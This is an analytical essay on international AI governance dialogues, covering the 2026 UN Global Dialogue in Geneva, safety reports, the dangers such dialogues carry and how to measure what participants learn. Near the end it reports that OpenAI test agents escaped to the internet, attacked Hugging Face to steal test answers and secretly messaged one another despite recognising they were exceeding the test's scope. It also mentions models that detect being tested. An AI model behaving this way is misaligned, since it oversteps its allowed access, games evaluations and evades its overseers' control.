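The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025 and opened it to every member state. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first meeting, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The meeting covered AI's opportunities, the gap between countries with and without the technology, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

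The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw governments and other participants starting to agree. The first is that AI holds promise for development if its opportunities are weighed against its risks and countries build capacity as well as access. The second is that divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them requires investment. The third is that human rights, particularly the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

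The four areas don't explicitly include loss of control or mass-casualty attacks, but delegates may still have discussed these risks or learned something. A list of points on which 163 delegations seem to agree will leave out anything that a large group of them finds doubtful or untimely. Joris de Mooij similarly argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

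Three legal scholars read the governments' statements for *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and found one recurring theme, universal access to AI. The governments were divided on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, didn't mention rights, dignity or freedom. The scholars also found that the governments said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security.

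*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a conversation about the meeting, held later that month under the Chatham House Rule. Several participants called Geneva a glass half full, and more than one thought it was the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract.

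### How many came?

Published figures for attendance in Geneva differ by almost a factor of two.

| Who gave the figure | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Rein Tammsaar, co-chair, before the summary came out | 2,200 | Over 100 |
| The co-chairs' summary | Over 3,000 | 163 |
| The European Union's diplomatic service | Over 4,200 | Over 170 |
| EJIL: Talk! | Over 4,200 | Nearly 170 |

Tammsaar gave his figures at a side event that the Global Network Initiative, a human rights organisation, wrote up. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the summary's figures, and EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) gives the EU's. The higher totals may include people who registered but didn't come, who watched online, or who were in Geneva for two other UN technology meetings that week. But Tammsaar also counted 1,800 "entities",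 whereas the summary counts just over 1,000 organisations, so his figures aren't simply an earlier or narrower version of the same count.

The best figure for the number of countries that took part is 163, which both the co-chairs' summary and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page give. The UN has 193 members, so about 30 sent no delegation. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 sat at the same table, but this is true only in the sense that all were entitled to attend. More than 60 ministers came, which may matter more for the transfer of understanding than the total number of participants, although a minister who flies in to read a statement may hear very few of the others.

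### What governments put first

The organisers consulted for six months before the meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

Governments that rank capacity-building above safety may still understand the danger, because a ranking shows only which subject comes first, not how much anyone cares about it. Suppose an official rates capacity-building at ten out of ten and safety at nine, while a campaigner rates them at five and six. The official ranks safety second but is more concerned about it than the campaigner, who ranks it first.

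"Safety" also covers much more than the risks discussed at IDAIS. Civil society sent the largest share of the submissions, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In the Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions describe sexual deepfakes and disinformation aimed at women as safety failures. They want audits of AI's social effects as well as technical tests. They also want governments to consider banning systems that meaningfully add to chemical, biological or nuclear threats, so their concerns include severe risks, though loss of control is not prominent among them. The top ranking most groups gave safety is therefore poor evidence that they share the worries of Bengio or Russell.

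Capacity-building is just as ambiguous. For some governments it means money, chips and data centres. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, calls for financing and measurable progress. Capacity-building can also mean people who can judge a safety claim. Experts at workshops organised by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argued that countries can't effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build. That is probably too strong, since many countries regulate aircraft and medicines they don't make, though they need engineers and pharmacists to do it. A ministry without AI specialists has to take a company's word that its model is safe.

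A speaker who wants to raise understanding of AI risk could use this overlap. An official who came to learn how to use AI in hospitals has an obvious reason to learn how to test a model before her ministry buys it, even if she may not see the point of a lecture on misalignment. The lesson on testing could also cover models that behave differently when they detect a test.

### Reports for everyone

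A government that can't send anyone to a dialogue can still read a report. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated someone to the advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

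Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. This is slow and lets them soften the wording, but it also forces officials from every country to read each sentence and argue about it. The AI experts don't need this approval, so they can write more freely and quickly, but a government can nominate someone to the advisory panel and then ignore the result.

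The UN has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from every region and were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and its members must present their findings at every Global Dialogue. In their preliminary report, published a week before the Geneva meeting, they warned that the length of software tasks AI agents can do was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. They added that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence.

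Some evidence suggests that people use these reports. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought that international meetings were converging on the same list of risks, from biosecurity to job losses, partly because of the two reports. They also thought the panel's report had helped the UN look beyond capacity-building to safety and security. The civil society coalitions used the panel's findings to argue for clearer rules on who is liable for harm. The Chinese think tank that warned about loss of control in May 2026 cited the International AI Safety Report.

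These examples show that the reports supply arguments and a common list of subjects. They are weaker evidence of understanding, because someone can cite a report after reading only its summary, or because it supports what they already wanted. None of the examples shows an official changing a decision because of a report.

Bengio leads or co-leads both reports, so their agreement also carries less weight than agreement between two independent warnings would. Tanner and colleagues list a critique by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others, who argue that the UN panel's report does not establish the panel's independence. If officials in some countries see both reports as the work of the same group, they may discount both.

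### Singapore's attempt to widen the circle

Singapore has tried to get scientists, companies and governments to agree on which safety research matters most. It held its first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and a second in May 2026. The second produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

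The contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, along with people from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes and India's technology ministry. Few other AI safety documents have contributors from so many competing companies. Developers who help write such a list must work out what they don't know how to do, which is close to the kind of joint work that should improve understanding.

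Bengio and colleagues go well beyond declarations of principle. They want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems. They also added research on how societies can withstand failures and misuse to the three original research areas: assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. They note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better science won't be enough without stronger incentives to use it.

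A section for policymakers explains the research in plain language. For example, it describes "uplift studies" as tests of how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities. An official with no technical training could learn a good deal from a few pages of this, more than from a declaration that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy".

But 13 countries is still a small group. All four scientists who convened IDAIS sit on the steering committee, as do Xue Lan, Chris Meserole (who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua talks) and the head of Concordia AI. The Consensus has brought in more new companies and Asian governments than new organisers. It is also an agreement on research priorities, not on how likely a catastrophe is.

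### Who is missing

Some people can't attend these meetings. In their read-out, the coalitions ask the UN to help participants from the global South obtain visas for the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The next AI summit will be in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. Delhi was cheaper, but its summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Language is a less obvious obstacle. Even for officials who attend, a long technical report in English is harder to read if English is their third language.

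Others attend but have little chance to speak with officials. The coalitions praised the co-chairs of the Geneva meeting but found that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly with each other, and that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented. Their complaints suggest that the meeting consisted largely of prepared statements, which would make it less useful for learning as well as less fair.

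The most powerful countries that stay away do so by choice. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to Geneva rather than a minister, and her remarks emphasised adoption and economic growth. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. So even if officials in every other country understood the risks, they would have little direct say over how developers build most frontier models.

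They would still have some influence. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, another German political foundation, reports that experts at one of its events said countries that buy AI or supply parts and energy for it have power because they can attach conditions. Companies want customers everywhere, and a purchasing rule can require a safety test without a treaty. Countries that will never train a frontier model can also suffer from cyberattacks or a pandemic that someone else's model helped to start, so their officials need to understand misuse to prepare for it.

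### What officials say they learned

AI Safety Connect was founded to involve the "global majority" in discussions of frontier AI safety. It meets at each AI summit and during the UN General Assembly, about six months apart, with panels, demonstrations and private workshops. These meetings offer a rare chance to hear ministers from smaller countries discuss frontier AI safety. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) covers a session in Delhi with two ministers from Southeast Asia.

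Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said that small states can't dictate the rules for systems built elsewhere but can translate science into policy. She compared AI to aviation, where regulators decide how far apart aircraft must be only after research, tests and simulations. The comparison shows that she understands well how a government should use evidence, but not how well she understands what could go wrong inside a model. Singapore also isn't typical of its region, because it is rich, has its own AI experts and organises the meetings that others attend.

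Malaysia set up a regional AI safety network while it chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2025, but its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Sangbu Kim, a vice-president of the World Bank, wanted poorer countries to join large technology companies in exercises where specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. An official who sees a chatbot leak private records during such an exercise would probably remember it longer than a speech about security.

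Speakers from other regions often focused on access. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda helped launch a UN-backed commission of leaders and company heads that prioritized people who are still offline. At the closing session in Geneva, a speaker from the Inter-American Development Bank discussed how Latin American countries could cooperate to keep control of their data and infrastructure, and how to pay for it. Speakers choose subjects to suit the occasion, so African and Latin American officials may still be aware of severe risks.

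These accounts mostly describe what governments need rather than what anyone learned at a meeting. Ministers on a panel also have good reason to be polite about international cooperation. A private survey of the same officials before they travelled and some months after they returned would be much better evidence.

The UN's own figures suggest that training is a weak point. According to an automatic transcript of the UN's closing session, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official reported that 66 UN bodies were running 623 initiatives to build AI capacity. Their output included 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but training and reporting on results together came to only 152. She said training was growing, but for now officials who want to learn more after a summit will find reports more easily than training.

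## Can a dialogue leave understanding worse than before?

A dialogue that teaches nobody anything wastes a few days and some money, but others could do harm. For example, an official might go home believing a false promise, or wanting her own country to build the dangerous technology first. Guest and colleagues, who favour dialogues, devoted a chapter of their 2023 report to such outcomes.

### Wanting the technology sooner

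An argument that AI could cause a catastrophe usually includes the claim that AI will be extremely powerful. A listener may remember that claim and forget the rest. Guest and colleagues think the uses of a powerful system are easier to grasp than its dangers, especially for people who build AI for a living. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a related problem he calls an "attention hazard". Drawing attention to an especially potent possibility can increase the risk even when the facts are public, because an adversary no longer has to search for it.

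*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples involving biological weapons. Japan concluded from the Geneva protocols against biological weapons that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and then developed and used them. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Unlike Japan and al-Qaeda, however, most participants in a dialogue are not looking for weapons.

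The 1975 Asilomar meeting is a closer comparison. Scientists came because they were concerned about the dangers, but Alex Capron, who attended, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that they were mostly excited about doing the work. He remembers them queuing at a payphone to tell colleagues about the advances they had just heard of.

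For AI, the evidence in 2023 was anecdotal. Guest and colleagues wrote that they and people they knew had repeatedly seen others respond to warnings partly by wanting to develop or use AI faster, at least for a while. They didn't say how many people had reacted differently.

Survey evidence is mixed. The closest to a direct test is *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 study by GovAI, a research centre that began at Oxford. The researchers told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then gave some of them a short article. An article quoting Elon Musk, which warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, reduced support for greater US investment in military AI by 27%. A similar warning quoting Stephen Hawking had little effect, as did an article urging America to stay ahead. None of the messages clearly backfired, but the warnings were about war, not about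 AI escaping control.

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that those who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of its military uses. The researchers had expected the opposite. Someone two points more worried on a seven-point scale was about 0.2 points more supportive, which they suggest is because some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. This is only a correlation, and the measure of worry also covered unemployment and the manipulation of voters.

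Many people seem to want AI to be safe and their own country to lead in it. In April 2026, most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that Americans also consider leadership in AI important to the national interest. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the preference for safety over innovation was weakest in China and India.

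People in a race may also respond more to their rival than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players chose it about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and when they were behind. The researchers found the last two patterns in exploratory analyses, after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas loss of control over AI could harm everyone. Still, a dialogue that leaves officials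 thinking their country is behind could encourage them to take risks, however well it explains the danger.

Some people in Washington already want to race. *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) quotes a commission that advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Technology companies promoted the idea of a race independently of safety dialogues. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which the head of Scale AI told President Trump that America must win the "AI War". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the idea of a race could make China feel compelled to race even if it isn't racing now.

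The best reply is that a full understanding of the danger should make racing less attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that as governments come to see uncontrolled AI as more costly, they have more room to cooperate. Suppose an official compares a joint halt, worth 0, with a race that her country has a 50% chance of winning. She values victory at 10, and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control, at a cost of 20. Racing is then worth

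0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.

If a dialogue persuades her only that AI will be more powerful, so that victory is worth 20, racing is worth 8. If it also persuades her that losing control of the AI would cost 200, racing is worth −10. She then prefers that both countries stop, provided she trusts the other one to do so. An organiser therefore needs to make sure guests hear and follow the whole argument.

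Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to keep discussion on safety and avoid dwelling on military uses, because these uses encourage people to think about winning. Facilitators of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue can't easily follow this advice, because the dialogue is about military AI.

### False reassurance and intelligence collection

Governments can use unofficial contacts to mislead. Founders Pledge recounts that during the Cold War, the Soviet KGB and the East German Stasi funded Western peace movements and placed agents in them to advance Soviet aims. Some of this work used citizen diplomacy. A Reagan administration official called Pugwash "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse", but the operations in peace groups don't prove he was right about Pugwash.

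Official diplomacy provides a clear case of false reassurance. In May 1990 the United States and Britain formally complained that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. According to a book presentation from the University of Maryland (2013), Ken Alibek took the Soviet reply, which his weapons organisation had helped write, to a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true.

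A scientist at a dialogue could mislead people more convincingly than that minister, because she might believe the false reassurance she repeats. She might also be honest about her own views but have no influence over her government. In one series of nuclear talks, Chinese delegates assured Americans that China would not make atomic threats over Taiwan. Founders Pledge, which advised on a grant for those talks, says that such claims need careful checking. False boasts can also do harm if a rival races to match an ability that doesn't exist.

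Intelligence collection is common enough that organisers expect it. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues were "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Participants who know about this may speak less freely, though it needn't leave anyone misinformed.

Founders Pledge recommends that organisers check where their money comes from, warn participants that some guests will report to their governments, and debrief ("hotwash") participants afterwards about which claims may be false or exaggerated. Cross-checking claims between dialogues helps less if the speakers aren't independent. Ten delegates who repeat the same ministry's instructions at ten dialogues provide only one piece of evidence. Founders Pledge says coordination between dialogues is very limited, so organisers probably do less cross-checking than they could.

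### The cost of meeting a rival

Participants may lose influence at home by meeting a rival. Some compatriots will think them disloyal, and officials may suspect them of conducting foreign policy without permission. If officials then stop listening, they will no longer hear from the people best able to explain the danger. A whole series of meetings can acquire this reputation, as Pugwash did in Washington, and Guest and colleagues note that various people associated with it suffered as well.

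A dialogue can also make AI risk look like a foreign concern. Founders Pledge warns that officials may dismiss an important risk as another country's idea, or see a dialogue about it as an influence operation. It suggests that organisers present the problem as a question and ask what the other side thinks, instead of telling them what to do.

There is less evidence of such damage from AI dialogues. They have continued despite the political tension. China Focus reports that researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI. But a list of meetings can't show how many people turned down invitations because they feared for their careers.

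Guest and colleagues suggest making clear that participants speak only for themselves, and inviting people from other countries so that the meeting looks less like private dealings between rivals. But when they wrote, the ten countries producing the most AI research were the United States, China, India and seven clear American allies, so inviting more experts could make a meeting seem biased against China.

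### False consensus

If people worried about their reputations stay away, the remaining guests may agree with one another even more. They could then leave more confident without being better informed. Confidence also rose after the Harvard lecture, especially among people who had known little beforehand.

A joint statement can mislead outsiders in a similar way. If 5% of 2,000 experts are alarmed, organisers can find 100 signatories. A minister who reads the statement sees 100 impressive names but learns nothing about the other 1,900 experts. Organisers could reduce this problem by saying how they chose the signatories and how many people declined.

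Experts are far from a consensus on existential risk. In their podcast study, Koçak and colleagues found 106 pessimistic conclusions about it and 87 optimistic ones. When they paired opposing conclusions, the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on relationships. Worried people may not notice how divided opinion is. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was.

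Some critics think focusing on catastrophe is a mistake. A 2023 Carnegie Endowment essay argued that concentrating on superintelligence could divert resources from more certain problems, encourage risky policies and exclude important voices from the debate. On this view, an official might learn a lot about loss of control from a dialogue but little about biased systems her ministry already uses.

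The best evidence against this worry comes from three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, which Hoes and Gilardi report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results leave open what happens to institutions' agendas and funding. A two-day meeting spent entirely on existential risk has no time for current harms, even if the participants worry about both.

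Critics also say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. The paper adds that more investment wouldn't necessarily distract anyone from present harms.

Catastrophe clearly didn't dominate the UN's first AI dialogue, which suggests that it isn't crowding out everything else at international meetings. Small safety dialogues do have a narrow agenda, but Guest and colleagues defend this as a way to make progress, and say that other meetings should address other risks.

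Warnings of extinction may also not work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that such warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. This is weaker evidence about officials, whom a dialogue can reach directly, but it is another reason for dialogues to cover dangers that people can already observe.

### Leaking know-how

Technical talk could help participants build more capable systems, since safety and capability research overlap so much. Guest and colleagues worry that this could speed up progress at the frontier and leave less time for safety work. It could also enable more groups to build dangerous systems, which would make agreement harder.

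However, they think a dialogue adds little to this risk. A researcher who wants to share a method can already publish or present it at a conference, and one who wants to keep it secret will probably be especially careful in front of a rival. The main exception is a researcher who is willing to discuss unpublished work.

The audience also matters. Lewis and colleagues argue that sharing an easily discovered danger does little harm if the only people likely to misuse it are skilled enough to find it themselves, but can be risky if many unskilled people are also likely to misuse it. By this reasoning, experts from leading laboratories could discuss some attacks among themselves that they should leave out of a public statement.

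Too much secrecy can also make understanding worse. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence for safety. When other laboratories later obtained the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence made it harder for others to find the mistake.

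Organisers can ban the sharing of specific methods for improving AI, or choose subjects that reveal little about them. IAPS suggests discussing, for example, ways to detect when a system is behaving hazardously. Guest and colleagues also suggest focusing on concepts more than technical details. That would reduce leaks but could make the meeting less convincing to AI experts, who tend to want technical evidence.

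### Which dangers have the best evidence?

The evidence is strongest for loss of standing. Historical records show that American officials kept their distance from Pugwash, and one of its leading participants admitted that political pressure had changed what he said. The next strongest evidence is for influence operations, which historians have documented, but mostly in peace groups. The clearest case of false reassurance came from official diplomacy.

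False consensus ranks third. Researchers have measured both rising confidence and mistaken beliefs about what others think, though not at a dialogue. Interest in capabilities ranks fourth because the evidence for it consists of anecdotes, one man's memory of Asilomar, and surveys with conflicting results. The evidence for crowding out is even weaker, since the best experiments found no such effect on individuals. Leaked know-how ranks last because, although the mechanism is plausible, Guest and colleagues give no example of a dialogue that caused it.

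The danger with the best evidence may not be the most harmful. One minister who leaves a dialogue determined to win the AI race could do more damage than several scientists losing influence. She might also leave more worried about AI, so an organiser who asked only how worried she was would count the meeting as a success.

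## How could the effect be measured?

To tell whether a dialogue worked, an evaluator needs separate questions about understanding, concern, and what each side thinks the other believes.

### What to ask

Asking people how well they understand AI isn't enough. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026, in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48%. Random guessing would average 50%. Among people who use AI daily, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was only 49%. Using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge, and attending a two-day dialogue with famous scientists could do the same.

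| Outcome | Example question | What would count as improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how a risk arises | How could a model that passes its safety tests behave differently after release? | A correct explanation in the person's own words |
| Understanding of the evidence | Which of these behaviours have researchers seen in existing models, and which are forecasts? | More correct answers |
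| Understanding of the uncertainty | In a 2023 survey, what chance did the median AI researcher give to human extinction or a similar disaster from AI? | An answer closer to 5% |
| Concern: probability | How likely is such a disaster if companies proceed largely unimpeded? | Neither direction by itself |
| Concern: priority | How would you divide ten new staff among AI, pandemics, cyberattacks and climate change? | Neither direction by itself |
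| Beliefs about others | What share of the other country's guests put the risk above 10%? | A guess closer to the true share |

Graders of the written explanations shouldn't know who wrote them or whether the writer attended a dialogue. For some questions, the correct answer should be reassuring, because otherwise a frightened person who has learned nothing could score well by always choosing the most alarming option.

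A probability estimate also reflects how well someone expects people to respond to the risk, so an evaluator could ask for it both with and without the Harvard survey's assumption that companies proceed largely unimpeded. It would be better to have people write a number than choose a range, because Harvard's lowest range, "under 5%", would have hidden a change from 0.1% to 4%.

Beliefs about the other side are the easiest outcome to score, because the evaluator can compare them with the other side's answers. Suppose the American guests think that 30% of the Chinese guests put the risk above 10%, but 60% do. If the Americans guess 50% after the dialogue and the Chinese answers haven't changed, the Americans' error has fallen from 30 percentage points to 10. This would show that the Americans understood those guests better, but not necessarily that they understood the Chinese government better.

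### Attendance, headlines and signatures

Organisers usually publish figures that are easier to collect than measures of understanding. Attendance shows how many people had a chance to learn. Press coverage depends on what editors find interesting, such as the presence of a Nobel laureate. A signature shows that someone was willing to endorse a text, but they may have agreed with it for years. Many of the same people have signed successive IDAIS statements, which doesn't show that they learned something new each time.

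The published accounts of IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue describe no test of what participants learned. Founders Pledge based its theories of how dialogues work on interviews, history and earlier research, and did not report such a test either. Organisers may have unpublished feedback forms.

Unofficial dialogues on other subjects have also proved hard to evaluate. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* points out that every dialogue is different, which makes a standard test difficult to design. People also want to measure different things, such as value for money, the effect on a conflict, or how well a facilitator's technique works. The article proposes taking a series of snapshots of a dialogue over time. In 2015 the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) commissioned a comparison of all its grant projects that used dialogue as a core strategy,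 to learn how effects spread from participants to other people. It noted that relatively few comparative evaluations had looked beyond the participants. A later USIP review drew on the existing evidence to help practitioners plan their projects.

Many conflict workshops try to change how people see an enemy, which is hard to score. AI safety dialogues should be easier to evaluate in this respect, because evaluators can ask participants questions such as how researchers test a model for deception, and grade the answers.

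### When the news does the teaching

People's views of AI also change without any dialogue. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in the spring of 2022 and another 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

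If someone had held a dialogue for these officials in January 2023 and compared their answers in the two springs, the dialogue would have seemed to raise support for regulation by 18 percentage points, even if it had no effect.

Hatz and colleagues can't be sure that ChatGPT caused the change, because other things happened that year. They also surveyed different people each time, so they don't know how many individuals changed their minds. Still, something other than a safety dialogue probably produced a large shift among officials across the country.

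Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in officials' answers to more detailed questions about how AI would affect jobs, surveillance, misinformation or the risk of war between great powers. Each official answered only some of these questions, and the researchers adjusted for the large number of comparisons, so the study could have missed modest changes. Still, the results suggest that officials became more worried in general without changing their minds much about what would go wrong. Across both years, just over half of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

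Officials learned something more specific from events in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking abilities when some of them reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 5 August, OpenAI researchers told a security conference that agents had been finding ways to leave one another messages since May. The agents' recorded reasoning suggested that some of them recognised they were going beyond the scope of the test but carried on, according to the Center for AI Safety. Two members of Congress then introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and other members demanded information from the companies or called for hearings.

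An official who attended a dialogue in June and answered a second survey in September would have had in mind the news about AI systems getting round their makers' controls. That detailed example might have improved her understanding as well as increasing her concern, so test questions can't separate the effect of the dialogue from the effect of the news.

An evaluator also can't take the size of this background change from a general opinion poll, because the size depends on which question is asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but gave no earlier figure for comparison. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises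 sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to data centres near people's homes rose by 12 percentage points in four months, while broader views of AI stayed the same. Most of that survey took place before the Hugging Face disclosure. Extending an old trend wouldn't work either, because trends can reverse. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes to AI had improved for two years and then worsened.

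### A comparison group

The solution is to survey similar people who did not attend. Suppose participants rate their concern on a scale from 0 to 100, and their average rises from 40 before a dialogue to 52 three months later. Over the same period, the average among similar people whom the organisers did not invite rises from 40 to 47. The estimated effect of the dialogue is then

(52 − 40) − (47 − 40) = 5 points,

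and not 12. The other 7 points probably came from the news, or from anything else that reached both groups.

This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the dialogue, which can be badly wrong. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. The figures are now 61% and 44%. Although the two groups started at almost the same level, an evaluator who compared liberals who attended a dialogue with conservatives who did not would have measured an effect of 20 percentage points even if the dialogue had changed nobody's views.

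Matching attendees with non-attendees by party, job and technical training would help. But organisers choose guests for qualities that are harder to record, such as curiosity about AI, and curious people may respond differently to the same news. Choosing attendees at random is safer.

### How many people

People's answers vary a good deal, so small groups can differ by luck. To compare two groups after a dialogue, an evaluator needs roughly this many people in each:

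n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d².

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. If d is 6 points and SD is 25, n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 36, or about 272 people in each group. All AI safety dialogues of the IDAIS type are far smaller than that.

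Surveying the same people twice reduces the number of people needed, because changes in answers usually vary less from person to person than the answers do. If the standard deviation of the changes is 15, an evaluator who surveys only participants needs 7.84 × 225 / 36 = 49 people. But without a comparison group, the evaluator would count the effect of the Hugging Face attack as an effect of the dialogue. Surveying both groups twice keeps the comparison and requires 2 × 7.84 × 225 / 36 = 98 people in each. The standard deviations in these examples are assumptions, which a small pilot survey could check.

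One dialogue still wouldn't be enough. With 20 participants and 20 people for comparison, the smallest effect that an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(2 × 225 / 20) ≈ 13 points.

The newcomers at the Harvard lecture moved by 12 on average, so even a meeting that worked as well as that lecture could appear to have no effect. Organisers therefore need to ask the same questions at several meetings and pool the results.

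Five meetings of 20 people would provide about 98 participants, but even that may be too few. People at the same meeting hear the same speakers and influence one another, so their changes are not fully independent. Suppose 5% of the variation in participants' changes comes from which meeting they attended. Each group of 20 then gives less information than 20 separate people would, by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The comparison group doesn't have this problem, so the number needed in each group is

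7.84 × 225 × (1.95 + 1) / 36 ≈ 145,

or about eight meetings. An average over eight meetings could also hide one excellent dialogue and one that left people worse informed. Eight is too few to work out which kind of meeting teaches best.

### Lotteries and waiting lists

Most organisers would want to choose their most eminent scientists themselves, but they could fill the remaining places by lottery, especially at the briefings for officials that often follow a dialogue. If 40 suitable people want 20 places, a lottery is arguably fairer than inviting the people the organisers already know.

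The lottery should be held after people have said they can attend, because many of those invited may not come, as happened with the Brazilian mayors. If half the lottery winners stayed away, a 6-point effect on those who attended would shrink to a 3-point difference between winners and losers. The evaluator would then need four times as many people to detect the difference.

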